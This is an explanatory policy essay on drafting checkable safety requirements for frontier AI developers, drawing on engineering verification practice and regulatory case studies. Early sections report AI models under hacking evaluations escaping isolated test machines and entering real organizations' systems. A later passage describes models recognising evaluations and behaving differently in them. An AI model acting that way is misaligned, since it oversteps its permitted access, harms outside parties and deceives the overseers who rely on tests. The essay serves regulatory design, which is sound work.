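# Drafting Inspectable, Verifiable Safety Requirements for Frontier AI Developers

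## What makes a safety requirement checkable?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For several years they set their own safety rules. Governments have now started to impose legal duties on them, such as assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or guarding the model against theft. A safety requirement is a statement of what a developer must do or achieve. It has practical force only if someone outside the company can find out whether the developer complied, which depends heavily on the requirement's wording.

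The developer builds the model and holds nearly all the evidence about it. The regulator is the public authority that enforces the law. For frontier models under the EU's AI Act, this is the European Commission. An inspector examines the developer with the regulator's authority and therefore has a legal right to see evidence. An outside verifier is a private body that examines the developer, usually under a contract. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, name accounting firms, security auditors, law firms and specialist evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as candidates. They point out that the people who run a company's safety program know whether they follow it, while customers, governments and sometimes the company's own board do not.

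Events in the summer of 2026 made the question urgent. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), called it possibly the first incident of its kind. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organization's systems. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the access.

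The break-ins happened because Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment wrongly believed that the machines had no internet connection. Anthropic also told the model this in its instructions. Anthropic lists a careful check of every internet path before testing as one of the measures that could have prevented the break-ins. The company's records were good enough to reconstruct the events three months later, but it had relied on an assumption about the test environment that a single connection attempt could have disproved.

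European regulators learned of both cases from the companies, which briefed the Commission before going public, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission has had new powers to oversee such developers since August, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, which covers a further OpenAI incident. OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to assess what its models had done, and Anthropic was in talks with METR about a review with access to all the transcripts. These reviews depend on the developer inviting outside verifiers, but a legal requirement also has to work when a developer would rather not invite them.

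### Inspectable and verifiable

An inspectable requirement leaves evidence that an outside inspector is entitled to see. A verifiable requirement has a stated test that would lead two competent inspectors to the same verdict. The acceptance criterion is the stated result that counts as a pass.

Take the protection of model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they are the model in the sense that matters to a thief: anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it without the developer's safeguards. A drafter might write:

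> The developer shall take appropriate measures to protect model weights.

Or the drafter might write:

> Every six months the developer shall have an independent security team spend ten working days trying to copy the model weights, starting from an ordinary employee's account. The developer meets this requirement if the team moves no part of the weights out of the storage system and the access log shows every attempt the team made. The developer shall keep the log and the team's report for five years and give them to the inspector on request.

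The periods in the second version are illustrative, and a drafter would still have to define "independent" and "ordinary". But an inspector could start work with it immediately, whereas with the first version they would first have to decide what "appropriate" means.

Engineers who write specifications for spacecraft and software met this problem long ago. According to *Writing Good Requirements* (2021), a good requirement can be verified by examination, analysis, test or demonstration, which rules out subjective words such as "easy". NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* lists more words to avoid, including "appropriate", "adequate", "sufficient", "robust" and "safe". It would be hard to write an AI law without several of these, and lawmakers often choose such words on purpose because they can cover attacks that nobody foresaw. Real rules use wording similar to the first version of the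 weights clause. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, as committing them to "appropriate security mitigations". The Code does narrow the phrase by requiring the mitigations to meet a security goal that names the kinds of attacker the developer intends to stop.

A requirement can be inspectable without being verifiable. Suppose the law kept the "appropriate measures" wording and let inspectors read all of the developer's security documents. Two competent inspectors could read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions if one compared the developer with a bank and passed it, while the other compared it with a weapons laboratory and failed it.

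A requirement can also have a precise test but give outsiders no way to see the result. Without its last sentence, the second version would be just as precise, but the report would stay in the developer's files. Something similar happened with the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, one of which was to protect unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the wording gave no clear criteria for deciding whether a company had complied. They wrote 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own, including three on weights (cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access), and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% across all commitments but 17% on weight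 security, where 11 companies scored zero.

A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would have received the same zero as one that guarded them badly. The companies had never promised to publish their security practices, and they had some reason not to. Several of the 11 also hardly develop models at all. Wang and colleagues had supplied much of the missing test, but they could not create a right to see the evidence.

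### Four ways to verify

Verification needs tangible evidence. *System Verification*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, defines this as information that factual results can show to be true. NASA's *Product Verification* describes four methods of getting such evidence, and all four apply to AI.

Inspection is the visual examination of a thing or its records. In NASA's example, a safety pin must carry a red flag with certain words on it, and someone checks by looking. For model weights, an inspector would compare the accounts in the access log with the list of people allowed to use the weights. This takes little effort, but a record shows only what a person or program wrote down.

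Analysis means calculation or modeling, which engineers use mostly when they have no finished product to try out. The obvious AI case is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies. California's SB 53 applies from 10^26 operations, according to Kodama and Chen. An inspector can estimate the total *C* by multiplying four numbers:

*C* = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak actually used × seconds of training

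A run on 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, performs roughly 1.04 × 10^26 operations if the chips work at 40% of that peak for 150 days (about 1.3 × 10^7 seconds). That is just over the law's threshold. At 35% of peak, the total is 0.91 × 10^26 and the law doesn't cover the run. The arithmetic is indisputable, but the result depends on a utilization figure that the inspector would have to get from the developer. Similar arithmetic can show how long it would take to steal a model's weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the storage system can send out no more than ten megabits a second, a thief needs about 18 days to copy all of them over the network.

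In a demonstration, someone uses the product and shows that it does what the requirement states, without collecting much data. NASA's example is a pilot who sits in a mock-up cockpit and reaches for each control. While the inspector watches, an AI developer could log in to a sealed test machine and try to open a public website. If Anthropic and its partner had done this on the affected machines, they would very likely have found the open connection before any model did.

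A test also uses the product, but under controlled conditions and with detailed measurements. The ten-day attempt to copy the weights is a test. In the AI field, a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold is called an evaluation. For example, an evaluator might send a model several hundred dangerous requests and record how many it refuses. NASA calls testing the most resource-intensive of the methods, which is a reason to keep it for questions that checking the records cannot settle.

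### Following the plan, and whether the plan is good enough

The second weights clause is mainly a performance standard, which prescribes a result and leaves the method to the developer. A design standard would instead prescribe the method, equipment or configuration, for example by requiring the developer to keep the weights encrypted on machines with no route to the internet. A management-based requirement would have the developer write, follow and review its own plan for controlling the risk.

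With a management-based requirement, an inspector can ask whether the developer followed its plan, or whether the plan was any good. Homewood and colleagues distinguish these questions. A compliance check, which they call a compliance review, examines whether a developer did what its own framework or the law requires, so a company that promises little can pass one every year. An adequacy check examines whether the framework's requirements are enough to keep the risk acceptable.

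Engineers make a similar distinction. NASA defines verification as showing that a product conforms to its specification, and validation as showing that it does what the customer needs in real use. A product can pass verification and fail validation if its specification is wrong.

The problem remains even when the law supplies the test. Our imaginary security team starts from an ordinary employee's account and has ten days. A developer could pass every six months and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service that spent a year on the attack and bribed an administrator. It could also pass because it hired a weak team. The compliance check would be correct in both cases. Judging whether ten days of insider attack is an adequate test for a given model requires considering who wants the weights and what they could do with them. Making a requirement more verifiable tends to make it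 narrower, and someone still has to assess what the test leaves out.

### From proposal to statute

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) was an early blueprint for regulation. It defined frontier models as highly capable general models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with them: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly through theft or open release. It therefore proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting duties to let regulators see what developers were doing, and ways to ensure compliance, which might range from voluntary certification to a license to deploy.

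Those proposals fit the two definitions above fairly well. Standards can supply the test, reporting can supply the evidence, and enforcement gives the developer a reason to care about both. The blueprint was much less specific about what would count as passing. Its initial standards included "thorough" risk assessments and outside scrutiny of models, but it gave no criterion for thoroughness. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that even their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use. Anderljung's co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In a shorter summary, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion of industry bias healthy. Their open questions included how to avoid locking in standards that turn out not to work.

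Governments first sought promises from companies. After the White House commitments of 2023, sixteen companies signed a further set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) went further than the White House commitments by committing each company to publishing a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. Companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

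The signatories accepted verifiability as an aim, but they wrote their own thresholds. On model weights, the text mentions "robust security controls", and "robust" is another adjective on NASA's list. The text does separate the adequacy of a framework from adherence to it, and says each company should explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the two. A company could satisfy this by stating that no outsider takes part.

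Most of the leading developers did publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which METR updates as new documents appear, counted twelve, eleven of which covered the security of model weights. Legislators then built on these frameworks. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and makes them liable to fines if they break it. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation", on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) records the date of the bill's introduction.

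At least in California, a company can now lose money for breaking a promise it could once have dropped quietly. The criteria for deciding whether a promise has been met have developed more slowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading companies, reported in January that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria for frontier AI existed, and left companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies to write them together.

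## Should a requirement fix the method, the result or the company's own process?

Anyone writing audit criteria for frontier AI first has to decide whether they should cover the methods and equipment a developer uses, the result it achieves, or the way it manages a risk. If the government leaves more of this to the developer, the developer has more room to find a better or cheaper way to be safe, but an inspector has fewer specific requirements to check it against.

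Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. A design standard could require every developer to run a classifier, a second program that screens questions and answers for dangerous content. An inspector would check that the classifier is running and that all traffic passes through it, which might take a day or two with the configuration files and logs. The developer would have almost no choice in how to meet the requirement. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes already work like this. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the US biosafety manual, which sets containment measures for each level of danger, including where to put handwashing sinks.

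A design standard fails when the required equipment is present but the danger remains. A developer could install a classifier that catches dangerous questions in English but misses them in Thai, and the inspector would still have to pass the developer. Developers would also have to keep their classifiers even after someone invented a better safeguard.

With a performance standard, the regulator might give ten biologists a week each to question the model, and fail the developer if they got usable answers to more than two of fifty secret questions. The inspector would look only at the score, so the developer could choose the cheapest way to pass, such as taking biology papers out of the training data, training the model to refuse, or checking who its customers are. The weak point is the test, because real attackers may spend more than a week and ask other questions.

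A management-based requirement would have the developer work out how people might misuse its model, choose safeguards, record its reasons and review the plan twice a year. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes an older example, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Plant managers must assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and tell the surrounding community about the risks, but the program does not prescribe a technology or a level of safety. An inspector reads the plan and looks for evidence that people followed it. The company can vary both its methods and its results, including how much risk it accepts. When such a requirement fails, the company's records are typically in order but the risk is badly controlled. The safety frameworks that California now enforces are of this type.

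### What a rule costs

Any of these requirements can be precise or vague. A principle states a broad aim and leaves its application to judgment, while a rule states in advance what people must do. In an example from Schuett and colleagues, "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle and a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. A driver can use the speedometer to check that they are within the limit, but a police officer and perhaps a judge have to decide afterwards what speed was reasonable.

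*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, compares the costs of rules with those of standards, which this field calls principles. A rule usually costs more to create because someone has to work out the right conduct in advance. A principle costs more to use because that work is left until later. People must interpret the principle before they act, and an authority must interpret it again when it judges them. Kaplow added that people who can cheaply find out what a rule requires are more likely to follow it than a principle whose content is decided only after they act.

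Some invented figures show how this works. Say that a rule for testing models for biological danger costs $5 million to write, because experts have to run trials and agree on a method, and that a one-sentence principle costs $500,000 in committee time. Applying the rule to one model costs the developer and the regulator $50,000 between them. Applying the principle costs $200,000, since the developer has to work out what would be enough and the regulator has to decide whether it agrees. The two cost the same after this many applications:

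*N* = ($5,000,000 − $500,000) ÷ ($200,000 − $50,000) = 30

With these figures, a rule recovers its cost within a month if it covers something that happens every day, but it isn't worth the money for something that happens once a year.

The choice between a rule and a principle depends on how often someone has to apply the requirement, so the small number of frontier AI companies bound by the law isn't enough to favor principles. If five developers each release a model every six or seven weeks, together they make about 40 releases a year, and the rule recovers its cost in nine months, assuming it stays useful that long.

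| How long the rule stays useful | Releases in that time | Total cost with the rule | Total cost with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | $6.0 million | $4.5 million |
| 9 months | 30 | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |
| 2 years | 80 | $9.0 million | $16.5 million |

A fast release schedule therefore creates more occasions to use a rule, but it probably also makes the rule obsolete sooner. A principle can also take less work to comply with over time. If the regulator publishes its decisions, later developers can copy what satisfied it before, and a small update to a model should need less work than a new model.

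The table leaves out the cost of errors in the rule itself. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it catches harmless conduct and underinclusive when it misses harmful conduct, and Kaplow's analysis covers both. When risks are severe, these errors can outweigh all the other costs. If one rule leaves the chance of a $10 billion disaster 0.1 percentage points higher than another does, its expected cost is $10 million higher, which is more than the largest gap in the table. For frontier AI, the choice should therefore depend much more on whether the regulator knows enough to write a correct rule than on the drafting budget.

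### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argued in 2024 that regulators did not know enough to start with specific rules. They proposed that governments begin with broad duties, such as reducing the risks from frontier systems to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside verifiers would closely watch how developers carried out these duties, and governments would urgently build up regulators' capacity to judge the results. The requirements would probably become more like rules as good practice emerged.

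The oversight they have in mind is demanding. Before deploying a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The regulator would have powers to investigate and to correct any problems it found, and some of its staff might work permanently in the developers' offices.

This sequence rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if some of them are false. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones but have incentives that diverge from the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules for it. Finally,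 they assume that developers are rich enough to cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires.

Most of this is plausible. The European Commission learned of this summer's break-ins from the companies, which fits the assumption about information. The assumption about incentives could support either conclusion, as Schuett and colleagues concede. A company that puts profit ahead of safety might interpret a principle in its own favor, but it might equally follow a rule to the letter and ignore its purpose.

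The argument depends mostly on the claim that regulators can judge better than they can draft, which is also its most doubtful claim. People can often recognize a good solution they could not have devised, but without a shared idea of what "good" means, even experts will disagree. A principle becomes verifiable as the regulator decides cases and writes down its reasons. A regulator that approves safety cases in private, without explaining why, could supervise developers for years without getting any closer to a rule.

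Schuett and colleagues also list conditions that would favor rules from the start: adequate safety measures exist and officials can put them into words, people outside the frontier developers can innovate on safety about as well as the developers can, or legal certainty is a key aim of the policy. They judged that these conditions were not yet met overall, though they thought rules could already specify what information developers must report. Evidently, not every industry follows the same order. American nuclear regulators started with concrete rules from in-house experts and later modified them in the direction of principles. In a paper for the Mercatus Center, a policy research center, Montgomery and McLaughlin use recent actions by the US railroad and aviation regulators to show how an agency can move from design standards to performance standards.

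After a series of workshops in the summer of 2023 with people from academia, civil society and industry, Toner and Fist sorted possible duties by how ready they were for use. They considered reporting duties ready. They placed security requirements next, because many standards for other software would also suit AI models. They considered mandatory evaluations premature, because experts had not agreed on a set of tests. They suggested that developers first report which tests they ran, so that regulators could later turn those tests into requirements.

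That way of sorting still makes sense, even if some entries would now move. For example, the first condition for rules holds for the sealed machines on which developers test their models' hacking abilities. It is well understood that such a machine should have no route to the internet, and an inspector can check by trying to open a website from it. A principle requiring "suitable isolation" would only add uncertainty.

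### Volkswagen and the limits of a test

An emissions limit is a textbook performance standard. In the United States, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that could detect an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health.

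The EPA had two ways to detect Volkswagen's defeat devices. Manufacturers had to test vehicles already in use and report the results, and the EPA ran its own tests in a Michigan laboratory. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, reported that neither had indicated a problem and that the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. European governments relied more on testing before sale and also missed the devices.

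The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, made the discovery after hiring researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how they fitted portable instruments to three diesel vehicles and drove them over five routes in California. One vehicle exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, though both passed the official test cycle in California's laboratory. The third met the standard on the road except in hilly country, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Yacobucci notes that a BMW diesel could meet the targets and concludes that technical feasibility does not seem to explain Volkswagen's decision.

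The university team received about $69,387 for the project, according to its own slides (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, on top of a multi-billion-dollar settlement over the cars.

The EPA had seen a very similar case before. In the 1990s it tested truck engines at more than a dozen combinations of speed and load and averaged the results. Coglianese and Nash recount in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* how manufacturers programmed their engines to meet the limit under these conditions but to save fuel on the open road. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, and the manufacturers settled for $83 million in 1998. They disputed that their software counted as a "defeat device", which the Clean Air Act already prohibited. That ban was therefore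 in force throughout the Volkswagen affair, but nobody was looking for violations where they occurred. The EPA added screening for defeat devices to its oversight a week after it accused Volkswagen.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that governments have preferred performance standards for reasons that remain largely theoretical, and that these standards work poorly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance. He wants regulators to keep performance standards as an option but compare them honestly with the alternatives. He also wants them to recognize that performance standards differ from one another, for instance in how close the measured result is to the real goal and in who has to prove compliance.

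Performance standards can also fail without fraud. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes cases where regulators overlooked something important when deciding what to measure. American officials required medicine containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults struggled to open the containers too, so after taking out the aspirin they left the bottle open within reach of children. Years later, regulators added a test of whether adults could open the containers. Early air bags met a standard based on dummies the size of an average man, but killed children and smaller adults in minor crashes.

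The AI equivalent of the aspirin bottle would be a standard that measured only how often a model refuses dangerous questions about biology. A developer could pass by making its model refuse nearly all questions about biology. Some of the students and doctors who needed answers would move to models with weaker safeguards, while the regulator would still record excellent results. As with the bottles, the remedy is to add a second test, with harmless questions that the model has to answer.

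### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's experience with houses shows what can happen when a rule requires a result but has no precise test for it. Until the early 1990s the country's building regulations prescribed materials and methods. To encourage innovation and efficiency, the Building Act 1991 replaced them with a code that set out how buildings had to perform. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that builders could still follow approved methods or propose an "alternative solution" supported by comparisons, tests and expert advice. The Act also let private certifiers compete with local councils to inspect and approve buildings.

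A Mediterranean style of house became popular soon afterwards. It had no eaves, and its walls had a continuous outer skin, often with no drainage gap behind it. From 1995, many builders framed these houses in untreated timber. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and the wind drives rain into cracks. Water got trapped in the walls and rotted the frames. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 dwellings were affected, with a consensus figure of 42,000, and put the cost of repairs at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices.

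*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) attributes this to gradual drift rather than any single decision. Designers and builders made separate changes for separate reasons, and each change removed one of the defenses that had kept conventional houses dry. People expected the new methods to work but had little evidence that they would, and the response to signs of trouble was slow. A later summary, *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*, points to weak feedback loops in how local authorities implemented the regulation, so failed buildings did little to inform decisions about new ones. Buyers generally thought official approval meant the house would not leak.

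The government revised the law in 2004. Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010), a thesis on the case, calls the new system more conservative but still performance-based. Councils now needed accreditation to approve buildings. Responsibility was still unclear in 2009, when a government review found that many designers thought the builder was responsible for meeting the code, while many builders thought the council was.

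The case is often used to argue against performance-based regulation, but the repair bill overstates the damage the law did. Layton points out that some buildings would have leaked under the old regulations too, that converting the NZ$11.3 billion to 1991 prices halves it, and that costs falling years later count for less when the decision is made. Zuccollo and Hensen give his estimate as a net cost of about NZ$1.4 billion. The freedom to innovate would have offset that cost if it had raised productivity by 1.8% a year. Zuccollo and Hensen call the evidence of a net loss inconclusive.

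New Zealand set broad goals, which is roughly the first of the three parts of what Schuett and colleagues recommend, but it neglected the other two. Few of the people who approved buildings could tell whether an unfamiliar wall would meet those goals. A government would repeat this mistake if it gave AI developers broad duties before it had staff who could judge a safety case.

### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

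Management-based requirements have some of the better evidence behind them, even though they demand the least. Fourteen US states adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Each plant had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The states did not tell plants which equipment to use or how much pollution to eliminate.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this variation between states to estimate what the laws had achieved. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared changes at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not. The plants that had to plan made larger cuts in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source by changing how they made things.

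The comparison is much better than a before-and-after figure, because a national trend would have affected both groups. It cannot completely rule out that the 14 states differed in some other way. The data also came from the plants' own reports to the federal Toxics Release Inventory, so Bennear also examined whether plants under the planning laws reported fewer chemicals. A separate study of pollution-prevention programs, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found that when programs improved regulators' ability to monitor plants, reported releases could rise or fall, depending on whether the regulators could verify the reports. Reported pollution may rise only because companies are reporting more honestly.

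One plausible reason for the success is that chemicals cost money. A manager who has to trace where a solvent goes may well find that the plant is wasting it, and then the plan pays for itself. AI safety may offer a few such savings, for example where better monitoring also catches fraud. But a developer that delays a release or restricts a popular feature loses revenue, so a duty to think about the problem is less likely to be enough.

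### Which lessons apply to AI

The Volkswagen case applies most directly to AI. A regulator that relies on a fixed test should expect companies to optimize for it, and should run other tests under conditions that resemble ordinary use. AI makes this harder because a model can learn during training to recognize an evaluation and behave differently in it, without any engineer intending this, whereas a carmaker had to write the cheating software. A ban copied from the one on defeat devices might not apply, because nobody would have built a device. The law would have to address the difference between a model's behavior in tests and its behavior in use, whatever the cause.

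Outsiders will also discover problems less often. Anyone can attach instruments to a diesel car and drive it, and researchers can similarly question a public AI model through an ordinary account. They cannot question a model that a developer uses only internally, or inspect the systems that store its weights. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. If legislators want outsiders to uncover problems as the West Virginia researchers did, they will have to give those outsiders a right of access.

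There are also far fewer frontier AI developers to supervise than building projects. When Layton wrote, New Zealand's 69 accredited councils were handling about 70,000 building consents a year, and most of the councils had limited expertise. A regulator with only a handful of developers could read every safety plan and station people in every company, so a government could avoid the superficial checking that let the houses leak if it paid for something better. But there are too few developers for a study like Bennear's to compare thousands of regulated companies with thousands of unregulated ones, so evidence that a law works will have to come from close examination of individual cases.

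Inspectors could also measure pollution in standard units, with nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometer and toxic releases in pounds, so measurements eventually showed both the Volkswagen fraud and the success of the planning laws. The danger from an AI model has no comparable unit, so a performance standard for AI usually has to measure something further from the goal, such as the share of test questions that a model refuses.

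Finally, New Zealand could repair the leaky houses or compensate their owners, and economists could still debate twenty years later whether the reform had been worthwhile. Zuccollo and Hensen's defense of the reform works because leaks and productivity gains can both be measured in dollars. The same defense would be much less convincing for a risk that could kill many people at once. Regulators can't count on learning from the first failure of that kind, which strengthens the case for requiring some known precautions in advance, even if that means losing some innovation.

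### Mixing the types

Schuett and colleagues note that hybrids of rules and principles are much more common in practice than pure systems of either kind, and they would set the level of detail separately for each requirement. Regulators should also choose between method, result and process one requirement at a time, because they know far more about some risks than about others.

A design standard fits the isolation of test machines, because the right method is known and easy to check. For biological misuse, a government could set a performance standard with secret questions that change every time, since a test can measure at least part of the result. For a risk that nobody can yet measure well, such as a model that works covertly against its developer's instructions, the government may have to settle for a management-based requirement with a serious adequacy check. Where the possible harm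 is greatest, it could apply several types at once. The developer would need to install the classifier, pass the biologists' test and maintain a plan for whatever both had missed. Any one of these might look redundant, but builders mistakenly thought the same of eaves, treated timber and a drainage gap when they considered each separately.

Critics can object that a mixture invites companies to look for the weakest duty. If the law offers a choice, for example between a prescribed safeguard and an equivalent of the company's own, a company under commercial pressure will choose whichever demands less. New Zealand's alternative solutions were such an option. If stricter duties apply only above some level of risk, a company will try to stay below that level, at least on paper. Toner and Fist give an example from finance, where American institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and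 some customers therefore split large payments into smaller ones. An AI developer could do something similar with its accounting of training computation, or design its risk assessment so that the model lands in the lower category.

The objection is a good one against optional duties, and drafters can mostly avoid it by making duties cumulative. The two tests for medicine bottles were cumulative, so a manufacturer could not choose between protecting children and letting adults in. Cumulative duties do cost more, and they bring back the rigidity of design standards, since a developer with a better safeguard would still have to install the old one. A clause could leave a narrow way out:

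> A developer may replace a safeguard required by this section only after the regulator has agreed in writing that the replacement protects at least as well. The developer shall provide the evidence that it does. The replacement does not excuse the developer from any test required by this Act.

The clause puts the burden of proof on the developer and keeps the performance test in force whichever safeguard the developer uses. But it also leaves the regulator to judge the developer's evidence. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, studied flexible regulation of buildings, food and nuclear plants, and found gaps in accountability that could allow subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it supervises. A frontier AI regulator using this clause would see the same few applicants every few weeks, usually with a release date approaching.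 If it had too few experts to contest their evidence, it would be tempted to accept it.

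## How is a safety goal turned into a clause an inspector can check?

Whether a government prescribes a method, a result or a process, someone has to write the clause that binds the company. Drafting usually starts with a goal, for example that a model under test must not attack anyone else's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic would surely have agreed with that goal a week before the break-ins of 2026, but an inspector visiting them then could not have used it to find anything wrong.

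A clause that an inspector can check has ten parts. The table shows them for an example clause about the machines on which a developer tests a model's hacking ability. The figures are invented.

| Part | Question for the drafter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Which party answers for the result? | The frontier developer, even if a contractor supplies the machines |
| Trigger | What event starts the duty? | The developer plans a test of a model's hacking ability |
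| Scope | Which things does the duty cover? | Every machine on which the model can run commands |
| Required state | What must be true? | The machine has no connection to the internet |
| Acceptance criterion | What result counts as a pass? | Attempts to open 20 websites, picked at random, all fail |
| Verification method | Who finds out, and how? | An engineer who did not set up the machine makes the attempts from it |
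| Records | What will prove it later? | The output of each attempt, with the time and the machine's name, for five years |
| Deadline | By when? | In the 24 hours before the test begins, and again after any change to the network |
| Exceptions | Who may depart from the rule, and when? | The regulator may approve a test that needs the internet if a person watches it throughout |
| Consequence | What follows a failure? | The test cannot begin, and a developer that begins it anyway pays up to $1 million |

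It is easiest to write the middle rows first. The drafter writes what would be true if the company achieved the goal (the required state), then what someone would observe in that case (the acceptance criterion). A machine can meet the criterion without being in the required state. If the 20 websites came from a published list, it might block those and still reach the rest of the internet, so the example uses randomly chosen websites.

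The parts of the clause in the remaining rows prevent evasion and confusion. If the law had bound "the operator of the test environment", Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the environment could each have left the check to the other. Some tests need a connection, and if the clause has no exception for them, staff will probably bypass it.

### Checking the draft

Engineers check the wording of a requirement before anyone builds to it. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard on the subject, each requirement should be necessary, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible and verifiable, among other qualities. A short *Checklist* for engineering students adds that a requirement should be traceable and any limit on the design should be justified. AcqNotes' *Requirements Checklist*, a guide to defense purchasing, calls for every requirement to have an owner, a date and a verification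 method. An appendix to NASA's handbook covers the requirements verification matrix, a table that pairs each requirement with its verification method. NASA also reserves "shall" for binding requirements and "should" for goals.

A singular requirement contains only one duty. "The developer shall encrypt the weights and vet its staff" contains two, so an inspector who finds encrypted weights and unvetted staff can't give a single verdict on the clause. Feasibility rules out a duty to prove that a model will never deceive anyone, because no known test could prove it. Traceability starts with giving each requirement a unique number, so that people can connect a test result or a later amendment to the duty it concerns. A drafter can check a clause for ambiguity by having two people independently judge the same evidence against it and comparing their verdicts.

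### Acceptance criteria in a nuclear license

American nuclear regulators have written such criteria into law on a large scale. Under their older procedure, a power company got permission to build a reactor and later applied to run it, so a finished plant could stand idle while people argued about it. Under the newer one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues a single license before construction and attaches a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). By law, the list must be necessary and sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant as licensed and will run it lawfully. The company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets every criterion. The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* explains its decision to let Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia start up.

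These entries from the Vogtle license appear, in fuller wording, in NRC's *Attachment 1 to License Amendment No. 30*:

| No. | Design commitment | Inspection, test or analysis | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | A tank holds enough water to cool the containment from hour 72 through day 7 | Inspect the tank | Its volume is greater than 780,000 gallons |
| 277 | Noise at the control-room workstations stays within 65 dB(A) while the emergency air system runs | Run the system and measure the noise, with the plant not operating | The noise does not exceed 65 dB(A) |
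| 227 | Certain equipment can withstand the design earthquake and still do its safety job | Test the equipment, analyze it, or both | A report exists and concludes that it can |

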